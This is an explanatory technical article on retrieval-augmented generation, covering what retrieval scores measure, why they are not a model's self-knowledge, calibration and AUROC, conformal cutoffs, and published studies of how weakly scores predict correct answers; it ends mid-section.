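# Retrieval Scores and Self-Knowledge in Language Models

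## What do retrieval scores measure, and what would self-knowledge be?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system fetches passages of text for a question and gives both to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. The model's knowledge from training doesn't include last week's research papers or a company's internal rules. RAG can supply such information, and is commonly used in customer-support chatbots and legal research assistants.

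The retriever, the part of the system that fetches passages, ranks them by a number called the retrieval score. Because every search already produces this score, developers often treat it as a sign of whether to trust the answer, showing the answer when the score is high and withholding it when the score is low. Citations in the answer serve a similar purpose. Whether either signal can substitute for a model's information about its own competence depends first on what the score measures.

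### From documents to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into chunks, because a whole manual or court filing is too long and too varied for a single comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes chunks of at most a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default of 800 tokens, with 400 shared between neighbouring chunks. An embedding model then represents each chunk as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The model is designed to give similar lists to texts on similar subjects.

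Splitting a document into chunks can remove the context needed to understand them. In Anthropic's example, a chunk from a financial filing reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter," without identifying the company or the quarter. To restore the context, Anthropic has a language model write a short note for each chunk, then embeds the note and the chunk together. In tests on the 20 top-ranked chunks, this lowered the share of relevant documents that the search missed from 5.7% to 3.7%. Combining it with keyword search and reranking lowered the share to 1.9%. These figures don't measure how often a model answered incorrectly.

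When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a list of numbers as well, and the retriever compares that list with those of the chunks. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of the passage. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by the product of their lengths removes the effect of length, so the result depends only on the angle between the embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

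Many systems run a keyword search alongside the embedding search. BM25, the standard formula, adds up how often each word of the question occurs in a passage, with more weight for rare words and a correction for long passages. It catches exact matches that embeddings can miss, such as "TS-999" in Anthropic's example of a search for "Error code TS-999".

Cosine and BM25 scores run on different scales, so a system that uses both needs a way to merge them. Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics*, built an open-source RAG system over roughly 230,000 physics papers and merged the two rankings by position. Each paper's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) from the two lists. A paper at the top of both lists gets 2/61, or about 0.033. This is the highest possible score, though it would suggest a failed search if read as a percentage.

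A reranker then scores the top-ranked passages again with a slower method. The common type, a cross-encoder, processes the question and one passage together and estimates how relevant the passage is. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019) adapted the language model BERT to output the probability that a passage is relevant. Anthropic reranked 150 chunks in its tests and kept 20.

Finally, the system puts the remaining passages into the prompt and the model writes its answer, with citations if the developer has asked for them. In Kumar and Kumar's system, the model (Google DeepMind's Gemma-4-E4B) first judges which of the papers are relevant and then writes a short report with references. The system computes all of the retrieval scores, whichever formula it uses, before the model starts writing the report.

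### High similarity, wrong year

An invented case shows how a good match can mislead. Suppose a town library has put its notices into a RAG system, and a reader asks what a replacement card costs in 2026. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers (768 in Kumar and Kumar's system), but two are enough for the arithmetic. Let the question have the embedding (3, 4). An old notice about replacement cards, which gives the 2019 charge of £2, has the embedding (4, 3). The current price list, which gives the 2026 charge of £5 among dozens of other items, has the embedding (0, 5). All three have length 5, so:

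- 2019 notice: (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- 2026 price list: (3×0 + 4×5) / (5×5) = 20/25 = 0.80

The retriever is working as designed when it ranks the 2019 notice first, because the notice is almost entirely about replacement cards, while the price list covers many things. If the system passes on only the top passage, the model receives the wrong year's charge with a score that looks like near-certainty.

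A correct match can also get a score that looks low. OpenAI's guide ranks three sentences for the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence that gives the date of the first lunar landing ranks first, with a cosine of only 0.65. A sentence about Neil Armstrong gets 0.43, and one about eating a moon cake gets 0.28. The order is right, but a cut-off of 0.7 would have excluded the answer.

The same cosine value can mean different things in different embedding models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared the cosine scores of six embedding models with human ratings of sentence similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The models ranked the sentence pairs much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but their cosine values differed widely. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one model and 0.189 under another. People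 rated about a quarter of the test pairs at 0.8 or higher, while the share of pairs with a cosine that high ranged from 17.5% to 84.5%, depending on the model. A fixed threshold can therefore be strict in one system and almost meaningless in another, even before considering whether answers are correct.

### From a high score to a correct answer

A high retrieval score is direct evidence only that a passage matches the topic of the question. A correct answer also requires that the passage contain the answer, that what it states be true and current, and that the model use the passage and report it correctly. Any of these conditions can fail without lowering the score.

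In the library's case, a notice announcing new charges for replacement cards "from January" could match the question closely but contain no figure. (Researchers call retrieved text sufficient context if it contains enough information for a definite answer, whether or not that answer is true.) The 2019 notice does contain a figure, which was once correct, but the cosine formula has no term for truth or today's date. Given both the notice and the price list, the model may copy from the wrong one, or ignore both and repeat a charge from another library's website in its training data. It may also find the right line but misstate it, changing £5 per card to £5 per year.

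Even if each of the five conditions holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, all five hold in only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases.

The model can also answer correctly from memory, without using the documents. If it did so in 30% of the remaining cases, overall accuracy would rise to 71%, with about 12 of those percentage points coming from memory. A retrieval score does not directly measure the model's ability to answer this way.

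Retrieved text can also cause a model to miss a question it could answer from memory. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) give an example in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Asked "Who won the most MVP awards in the NBA?" without any documents, the model correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar". The retrieved passage, which human judges had marked as relevant, mentioned a player who had won the award a record six times but didn't name him. With that passage in the prompt, the model no longer gave the right answer. Tian and colleagues measure the usefulness of retrieved text as the quality of the answer with it minus the quality without it, called retrieval gain here. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the gain in this example is −1.

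High and low scores can therefore go with right and wrong answers in any combination. The examples below again come from the imaginary library.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | A reader asks about Sunday opening hours. The current notice scores 0.94, and the model copies the hours from it. | A reader asks for the 2026 card charge. The 2019 notice scores 0.96, and the model answers £2. |
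| **Low score** | A reader asks for the capital of Peru. No notice scores above 0.30, and the model answers "Lima" from memory. | A reader asks what the 3D printer costs per hour. No notice covers it, the best match scores 0.35, and the model makes up a price. |

A threshold on the score handles the top left and bottom right cells well. But it lets the outdated charge through and blocks a correct answer about Peru. How well a threshold works depends on how many questions fall into each cell, which varies with the documents, the questions and the model.

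### Three tests for self-knowledge

For judging retrieval scores, it is enough to define self-knowledge as information that a model has, and can use, about whether it will answer correctly. The word can also suggest awareness, which is a separate and much harder matter. Three tests can check whether a model has self-knowledge in the narrower sense.

First, the signal has to predict whether the model's own answers are correct. An experimenter can test this by asking the model several hundred questions, grading the answers, and checking whether the signal was higher for the correct ones.

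The signal must also carry information that an outside observer lacks. Someone who has never used a model can still guess that it will do better on the capital of France than on the name of a village priest in 1740. That guess relies on features of the question, which *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) calls public because any model that processes the question can pick them up. Private information, by contrast, includes whether the model's recall of a fact succeeded. A model has privileged access if it has such private information. Experimenters test for this by predicting whether a model will answer correctly, first from its own internal activity and then from another model's, and comparing the results.

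The model also has to act on the signal, for instance by searching, hedging, or abstaining (declining to answer) when the signal is low. A signal that doesn't affect the model's behavior is information inside the model but not self-knowledge in this sense, even if an engineer can extract it with special tools.

A retrieval score may well have some success on the test of prediction. When a collection holds nothing on a subject, scores will tend to be low, and a model without good memory of the subject will tend to answer badly. The score has trouble with the test of the outside observer, because anyone with the retriever, the question and the document collection can compute it without running the language model.

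Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions with the same retrieved passages, and one gets 60 right while the other gets 90. The stronger model is right on at least 30 questions that the weaker one gets wrong. The retrieval scores are identical for both models, so they can't reflect the difference between the models on those questions.

In some products, the language model helps run the search. OpenAI's *File search* describes a setup in which the model decides when to call the search tool. OpenAI also describes a version of the tool that rewrites users' questions and splits complex ones into several searches. If a new model searches at different times or words its queries differently, the scores can change, but they still measure how well a query matches a passage.

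The other complication is that retrievers contain language models of their own, and what those models have learned can affect the score. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer they contained. The more strongly a retriever's underlying model favoured one answer, the larger the score advantage of the sentence containing it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. A weaker version of the pattern (0.13 to 0.30) appeared even when the sentence with the favoured answer stated the wrong relation, as when a question is about someone's birthplace but the sentence is about where they worked. The test sentences were short and came from templates, so the size of the effect in ordinary documents is still unknown. But a high score can partly reflect what the retriever's model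 has learned, which may be quite different from what the model that writes the answer has learned.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers measure how well a signal predicts correctness in two ways that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. With good calibration, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its exact values.

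Take ten questions, with the system's confidence in each answer and the result:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The five most confident answers have an average confidence of 0.85, and four are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The other five have an average confidence of 0.60, but only two are right, an accuracy of 0.40. The system is overconfident, mainly in the lower-confidence group. The average of the two gaps, 0.05 and 0.20, is 0.125. Researchers compute expected calibration error, the common summary figure, in the same way, usually with more groups and with each group weighted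 by its size.

To measure discrimination, we pair every right answer with every wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 19 of them. The other five are pairs where the wrong answer at 0.85 outranks one of four right answers, or the wrong answer at 0.65 outranks a single right one. The fraction 19/24, or 0.79, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

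A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the system had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.60, its calibration would have been perfect, since six of the ten were right, but every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be 0.5. Halving all the numbers in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.79 but lowers the average confidence to 0.36, far below the 60% of answers that were right. Someone deciding which answers to withhold mostly needs discrimination, while a user who reads "80%" on a screen is relying on calibration.

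The meaning of a score also depends on what it is calibrated to. Tacheny fitted, for each embedding model, a function that converts its cosines to the human similarity scale without reversing their order. On new sentence pairs, the calibration error, which had been as high as 0.359, fell below 0.04 for all six models. After calibration, a score of 0.8 means that people would rate the two texts as about 0.8 similar, not that an answer has an 80% chance of being right. To estimate the chance that an answer is right, a developer would have to fit the scores to graded answers from a particular model and check the fit again after every change of model.

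### Match scores under the name of confidence

Commercial documentation has often blurred this distinction. Microsoft's QnA Maker compared a user's question with a list of stored questions and returned the answer attached to the best match, along with a score from 0 to 100. According to Microsoft's *The confidence score of an answer*, this score indicated "the confidence that the answer is the right match", and a score above 70 meant "high confidence" and typically came with an answer that fully dealt with the question.

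This is a fairly natural way to speak about a service that returns prewritten answers, and Microsoft advised customers to test their own thresholds. But the number behaved like a match score. Customers could raise it by adding the user's wording to the knowledge base as an alternative question, which didn't change whether the answer was true. The score could also differ slightly between the test and published versions of a knowledge base with identical content, because they used different search indexes. Microsoft announced QnA Maker's retirement for March 2025. Microsoft's *confidence score* page for the successor service repeats the sentence about the right match word for word, and Microsoft will support that service until March 2029.

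Amazon Web Services (AWS) also describes the confidence scores in its search service, Kendra, in two different ways. Its announcement, *Amazon Kendra launches confidence scores* (2020), describes them as showing "the estimated accuracy of a search result", in four grades from low to very high. AWS's technical reference, *ScoreAttributes*, still names the field "ScoreConfidence" but defines it as "a relative ranking for how relevant the response is to the query". An estimate of accuracy is a claim about calibration, whereas a relative ranking only orders results by relevance. Kendra stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Kendra API Reference*.

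Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, gave the match score to the language model as a statement about the model's own certainty. Their RAG system, CERTA, computes the cosine similarity between the question and the retrieved text and inserts it into the prompt after the words "Your overall certainty is". Across two language models, "I don't know" answers rose from 124, when the prompt only asked for honesty about certainty, to 149, when it also contained the score and an explanation of how to read it.

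This appears to meet the requirement that a model act on the signal, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the number from that of the explanation. Most of the questions also concerned preferences, opinions or morals, where caution is often appropriate regardless of what the model knows. The number had little to do with the model's certainty. Di Scala and colleagues note that it tended to stay around 0.5, because only identical texts reach a similarity of 1.

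## Does a high retrieval score mean the answer is in the retrieved text?

A retrieval score might be a poor measure of a model's certainty and still be a good indicator of whether the search found a passage that contains the answer. The model could still answer incorrectly with that passage in hand. Even judging whether a passage contains the answer is difficult, partly because the usual search always returns something, whether or not the answer is there to be found.

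### A search without a "no match" result

Most RAG systems use a top-k search, which passes on the k chunks with the highest scores, often five or ten. The search selects chunks by rank, so it returns k of them whether or not any are useful. If no notice in the imaginary library covers the 3D printer, a question about its price still retrieves the five nearest notices, in the same format as five good matches.

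Veselý (2026), in *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, a student research project at the Czech Technical University in Prague, lists such "out-of-corpus" questions among four common retrieval failures. The other three occur when the question and the right chunk have distant embeddings, when the answer requires several chunks that no single search returns together, or when users' questions drift away from the kind the embedding model was trained on. All four are easy to miss because the language model writes just as fluently after a failed search.

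The obvious remedy is to discard every chunk below a certain score and report "no match" if none remains. But this cutoff requires more of the scores than ranking does. To rank well, a retriever only has to score the right chunk above the wrong ones for the same question. For a cutoff to work, every right chunk must score above every wrong chunk across all questions. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) use this stricter condition, with a single threshold for all questions, in their mathematical model of retrieval in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*

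Suppose that for a question about parking, the right notice scores 0.62 and the highest-scoring wrong one scores 0.55, while for a question about room hire they score 0.85 and 0.71. The right notice ranks first both times, but no single cutoff works for both questions. It would have to be at most 0.62 to keep the right notice on parking, and above 0.71 to exclude the wrong notice on room hire.

A cutoff chosen for one retriever is even less reliable when used with another. Tacheny's comparison showed how much the meaning of a cosine varies between embedding models, and other scores also have different ranges. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, while a dot product, which is the cosine formula without the division by length, grows with the length of the embeddings. BM25 has no fixed maximum.

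The same retriever can also need different cutoffs for different collections. Suppose an irrelevant chunk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 0.7. In a collection of 1,000 irrelevant chunks, there is about a 10% chance that at least one scores that high. With 100,000 chunks, the chance is over 99.9%. Adding irrelevant documents can also push relevant ones down the rankings, an effect researchers call "drowning in documents". In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) merged a million passages from the web-search dataset MS MARCO into SciFact, a much smaller scientific collection. Recall@10, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first ten results, dropped by roughly 20%, although all the relevant documents were still in the collection.

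### How a passage without the answer can win

Certain features raise a passage's retrieval score, so some irrelevant passages score highly. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, studied these features in retrievers that compare embeddings. To control exactly where a fact appeared in a document, they used Re-DocRED, a dataset for training programs to extract facts from Wikipedia articles. Its annotations record each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Albert Einstein", "educated at" and "University of Zurich". A template turns the subject and relation into a question, "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and the object is the answer.

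The researchers kept questions whose answer appeared in just one sentence of the article. By moving, replacing or surrounding that sentence, they could make two documents that differed in a single respect, and then compare their scores. Each test used 250 questions. In four of the tests, both documents contained the answer, but the retrievers consistently preferred one of them:

| Bias | Preferred document | Other document |
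|---|---|---|
| Short documents | The answer sentence alone | The answer sentence and the rest of the article |
| Early position | The answer sentence comes first | The answer sentence comes last |
| Repeated entities | Two extra sentences name the subject | Two extra sentences don't name it |
| Literal matches | Uses the same short name as the question ("NYC") | Uses a longer name ("New York City") |

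Another test checked whether the answer itself made a difference. One document began with the answer sentence, and the other began with a different sentence about the same subject. The best retrievers, two versions of a model called Dragon, clearly preferred the document with the answer. The original version of Contriever, which learned without labelled search results, leaned the other way. Across the retrievers, the preference for the answer was often weaker than the preference for a short document, an early position or a literal match. (The comparison rests on t-statistics, which reflect how consistent a difference in scores is, as well as how large it is.)

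Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that compression causes the preference for short documents. When a whole document is compressed into a single embedding, unrelated sentences dilute the part that concerns the question.

A further test combined the biases. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", one document repeated the game's title twice and added that the game had received mixed reviews. The other named Ubisoft as the publisher, in a sentence placed between sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across eight retrievers, the document with the answer scored higher in 0.4% to 8% of the 250 pairs, or one to twenty pairs. ReasonIR-8B, a larger model than most of the others, had the highest percentage.

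These documents are deliberately lopsided, so the result doesn't estimate everyday performance. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions people typed into Google, five of the same retrievers had a Recall@10 between 68% and 75%. But the biases also seem to matter outside the constructed pairs. When the researchers examined 60 retrieval errors, they linked 33 to long documents, 19 to a missing answer and 11 to literal matching, with some errors in more than one group.

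To see the effect on answers, they gave the documents to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the document that contained the answer, the larger version got 93.6% of the questions right and the smaller one 88.0%. With the document about mixed reviews and others like it, accuracy was slightly lower than with no document, because the models sometimes replied that the document didn't provide the information.

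The worst result, a 34% drop compared with no documents, came from a "poisoned" version that also contained a false answer, such as Electronic Arts in place of Ubisoft. Five of six retrievers ranked the poisoned document above the true one every time. The drop therefore reflects the effect of a planted falsehood that a retriever has ranked first, not just retriever bias. The prompt also told the models to answer based on the document, which may have made them more likely to repeat its error.

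### Negation and the limits of one embedding

Retrieval models handle negation poorly, even in ordinary sentences. "Members pay for room hire" and "Members do not pay for room hire" have the same subject and nearly the same words, but give opposite answers to a question about charges. On *NevIR* (2023), a benchmark for negation in search, embedding models did worse than a random ordering. So did keyword-style models and multi-vector models, which keep a separate embedding for each token. Cross-encoders, the common type of reranker, did slightly better than random. Training on examples with negation helped considerably, but the models still performed worse than humans.

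van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the experiments with newer models and added a second set of questions, which ask for some things and exclude others. Only cross-encoders and language models that rerank a whole list of passages did reasonably well on both. For questions that turn on a "not", a reranker's score is therefore better evidence than the cosine from the first search.

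A more general limit comes from geometry. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that embeddings of a fixed length can't return every possible combination of documents. Their argument has four steps:

1. A question may have any k documents in the collection as its right answers. To handle every case, each possible set of k documents needs a question embedding that ranks exactly those documents first.
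2. Small errors shouldn't upset the ranking, so every document in the set must beat every document outside it by a clear margin, say 0.2 in cosine.
3. Take two different sets, with document A only in the first and document B only in the second. The first question embedding must score A at least 0.2 above B, and the second must score B at least 0.2 above A. If all embeddings have length 1, this is possible only when the two question embeddings are at least 0.2 apart.
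4. Embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, and only a limited number of points fit there at that distance from one another. With d numbers in each embedding, the limit is at most 11ᵈ.

The number of possible sets therefore can't exceed 11ᵈ. A collection of a million documents has about 500 billion possible pairs, for which the formula requires only 12 numbers per embedding. For sets of 1,000 documents from a collection of ten million, it requires at least 4,257 numbers per embedding, more than the roughly 4,096 in the largest embeddings researchers use.

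Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to show the problem in plain language. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct profiles, and together the questions cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into the first 100 results. BM25 scored nearly perfectly, but on a smaller version of the test, replacing the original words with synonyms cut its performance by more than 89%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the 46 profiles directly, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

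The geometric limit is real, but it probably doesn't explain these failures. S and colleagues point out that five numbers per embedding are enough for LIMIT if the right profiles only have to outscore the others by some margin, however small. Bangachev and colleagues proved that embeddings can achieve nearly the best possible margin with a length that grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. S and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the documents, since long lists of unrelated likes are rare in ordinary text. Extra training on such data raised their model's Recall@10 from about 1% to about 40%, but lowered its recall on MS MARCO by more than 40%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8% after extra training on examples that shared no liked items with the test.

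Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two explanations on 20 datasets. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known right documents to calculate a nearly ideal embedding for each question. Searching with these embeddings would have found at least 95% of the right documents on nearly every dataset. Searching with the question embeddings that actual models produced rarely found more than 50%, and often found less than 25%. Many of the datasets are deliberately hard, with questions that share few words with the right documents, but the document embeddings had enough capacity. The models failed because they put the questions in the wrong place among the documents. When that happens, the highest scores go to whatever documents are nearby.

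### The shape of the score list

The case for retrieval scores is stronger when a system looks at the whole list of scores instead of the top one. Search researchers have long studied how to estimate the success of a search without knowing the right answer, a field called query performance prediction. Many of their formulas use the spread of the scores. Take two searches with these top five results:

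- Search A: 0.82, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58
- Search B: 0.82, 0.81, 0.81, 0.80, 0.80

The top scores are identical, but the standard deviation is about 0.09 for search A, where one chunk stands out, and 0.007 for search B, where all five chunks score nearly the same. One classic measure, normalised query commitment, divides this standard deviation by a baseline score for the whole collection. This partly corrects for the differences between collections that make a fixed cutoff unreliable.

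Veselý built a predictor called GeneralQPP on the same principle. It feeds a small neural network 24 features, which describe the shape of the score list, the wording of the question, and the typical level of similarity in the collection. The test used 14,514 questions about page images of documents from eight fields. GeneralQPP reached an AUROC of 0.856, so it would rate a successful search above a failed one about 86% of the time. The older formulas reached 0.835. A language model that judged the retrieved pages took far longer and reached only 0.649. On questions about Czech nuclear regulations, a combination of GeneralQPP and a language model reached 0.931.

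These are good results for a method that doesn't use the retrieved text. However, a search counted as successful if at least one of the first ten pages was relevant, and a relevant page may lack the answer, like the passage about the basketball player who won six awards. GeneralQPP might also be vulnerable to the documents that Fayyaz and colleagues constructed. A short passage that repeats the subject's name could easily score far above the others, and successful searches tend to produce the same pattern.

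### A cutoff with a statistical guarantee

With a predictor like GeneralQPP, the developer must still choose a cutoff. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a cutoff so that a specified share of correct items passes. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) applied it to retrieved chunks in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*.

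The developer starts with calibration questions whose correct chunks are known and records those chunks' scores. If there are 19 scores and the aim is to keep 90% of correct chunks, the cutoff is the second-lowest score. When a new correct chunk is added, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. It misses the cutoff only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of passing, or 90%. In general, with n calibration scores and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th highest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.

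The method works for any distribution of scores, provided the calibration chunks and the new chunk are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any outcome. Exchangeability makes the new chunk equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A developer who calibrates on short factual questions and then opens the system to long legal ones has probably lost the guarantee.

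The guarantee is that 90% of correct chunks will pass the cutoff, which is also easy to misread as 90% of the passing chunks being correct. If a search returns 10 correct chunks and 90 wrong ones, a cutoff that keeps 9 of the correct chunks and 30 of the wrong ones meets the target, but only 9 of the 39 chunks kept, or 23%, are correct. Geissler and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of how many passing chunks are correct, which their procedure does not support. Veselý proves the guarantee for how many correct chunks pass, and adds that it holds only on average. For a particular type of question, far fewer correct chunks can pass unless the developer calibrates for that type separately.

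Geissler and colleagues tested the method on 13 datasets, using BM25 and the first ten chunks for each question. In 12 of the datasets, a chunk counted as correct if it came from the right document, whether or not it contained the answer. With a target of 90%, they expected about 90% of questions to have at least one chunk above the cutoff. The figure was 91.1% on Natural Questions and close to the target on most of the others, but only 75.8% on FinQA and 61.4% on TAT-QA, two finance datasets.

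The problem comes from retrieving only ten chunks. If the correct chunk ranks fortieth, no cutoff can keep it, because the cutoff is applied only to the top ten. It is also missing from the calibration data, which contain only correct chunks that ranked in the top ten. These are not exchangeable with correct chunks in general, because they were easier to retrieve. If the correct chunk ranks in the top ten for 70% of questions, and the cutoff keeps 90% of those, it is kept for only 63% of questions.

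Adding a reranker caused the opposite distortion on Natural Questions. It moved so many correct chunks into the top ten that it pushed wrong ones out, and the share of questions with a chunk above the cutoff rose past the expected level. Geissler and colleagues therefore recommend comparing this share with the target before relying on the guarantee.

The comparison also predicted fairly well whether the cutoff would help the language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B. On ExpertQA, where 93.7% of questions had a chunk above the cutoff, a second model judged 53.0% of answers consistent before the chunks below the cutoff were removed and 59.5% after. The same filter lowered the share judged consistent from 59.7% to 49.5% on FinQA and from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA.

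## How well do retrieval scores predict a correct answer?

A library that withholds answers after a poor search does so to avoid giving readers wrong ones. For that purpose, the retrieval score only has to be higher, on the whole, for questions that the model answers correctly, even if it doesn't always identify the right passage. This could happen indirectly, because the documents tend to cover popular subjects well and the model can often answer questions about them without retrieval.

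To test this, researchers record retrieval scores for a few thousand questions, have a model answer them using the retrieved passages, and check whether higher scores went with better answers. In most published tests, higher scores did go with better answers, but only weakly.

### Top score, spread and height

The measures in these tests come from query performance prediction. The simplest is the top score, which is the retrieval score of the first-ranked passage. Normalised query commitment (NQC), the measure of spread described earlier, divides the standard deviation of the top scores by a baseline score for the whole collection. The retriever computes this baseline as if the collection were one long document, nearly all of it irrelevant to any one question. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, also use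 weighted information gain (WIG), which measures how high the top k scores stand above the same baseline:

WIG = average of the top k scores − collection's score

NQC and WIG can disagree. In the earlier example, two searches both have a top score of 0.82. One has a single chunk far ahead of the rest, and its top five scores average 0.64. The other has five nearly equal chunks, which average 0.81. Suppose the collection's score is 0.40 in both cases.

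| | One chunk ahead | Five equal chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| NQC | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| WIG | 0.24 | 0.41 |

NQC is higher for the first search and WIG is higher for the second, though both searches have the same top score. Either measure could be right, because five chunks with equal scores may be five good notices on the subject or five copies of last year's notice.

### Retrieval signals against the model's own confidence

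Tian and colleagues, whose basketball question appeared earlier, compared such measures with a signal from the language model. They gave the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions to a compressed version of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and limited its answers to five words. The passages came from three retrieval set-ups: BM25 alone, BM25 followed by the reranker MonoT5, and the embedding model E5.

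Each answer's grade was its F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Lima" and the model answers "Lima, Peru", half of the answer's words are in the reference (a precision of 0.5) and all of the reference's words are in the answer (a recall of 1). F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

The signal from the language model was answer perplexity. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each token, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of 1/√0.36, or 1.67. If both probabilities were 0.9, it would be 1.11. Low perplexity means the model assigned high probabilities to its own wording, so perplexity is a simple measure of confidence. The researchers reversed its direction so that a positive correlation means more confident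 answers were better.

With two passages in the prompt, the rank correlations with answer quality were as follows:

| Signal | BM25 | BM25 and reranker | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Top score | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Several retrieval measures combined | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Answer perplexity | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Retrieval measures and perplexity | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

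A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the signal put the answers in exactly the right order, and 0 that it was no help. If every answer were simply right or wrong, and a share p were right, the correlation ρ would convert to an AUROC like this:

AUROC = 0.5 + ρ / √(12p(1 − p))

When half of the answers are right, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and 0.4 to about 0.73. The conversion is only approximate here because F1 gives partial credit. By this estimate, the top score alone would rank a right answer above a wrong one roughly three times in five.

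In this experiment, the combined retrieval signals predicted correct answers about as well as the model's confidence in its own answer. Combining the two kinds of signal worked better than using either alone with all three retrievers, possibly because they detect different failures. For example, a model may have high confidence in a price it made up after a failed search, but low confidence after a good search because the passage contains two possible figures.

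The combined retrieval signal, however, uses more than a retrieval score. Some of its components measure how tightly the embeddings of the question and passages cluster, or how similar the top passages are to one another. Another is a text model trained to predict how highly the first relevant passage ranks. Tian and colleagues fitted the weights of these components on 8,757 other questions with known answers. A developer who only thresholds the top score gets the result in the second row of the table, not the third.

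No measure was best with every retriever. NQC's correlation was negative after reranking, probably because reranker scores don't follow the pattern NQC relies on.

Tian and colleagues also varied the number of passages from two to ten, using the E5 retriever. As passages were added, the retrieval signals became less accurate, while perplexity became steadily more accurate. Adding the retrieval signals to perplexity improved the prediction much less with ten passages than with two. This is probably because a longer prompt gives the model more to select, combine and misread, all after the retriever has finished. Many RAG systems give the model five or more passages, so the results for two probably overstate how well retrieval scores work in those systems.

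### When the questions need reasoning

The questions in Natural Questions are mostly about single facts that a passage can state outright. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, ran a similar test on BRIGHT, a set of 1,384 questions for which matching by subject is often not enough to find the right document. For example, a question may be a maths problem, while the useful document is about a theorem that the problem never mentions.

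They gave the top five documents to Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model than Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4o judge the answers against the documents known to be relevant. Then they simulated abstention by having the system answer only the questions with the highest top score, or only those with the largest gap between the first and twenty-fifth scores. The figures are averages over 11 retrievers, though one of the paper's captions has 14.

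| Answer rate | Accuracy, selecting by top score | Accuracy, selecting by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

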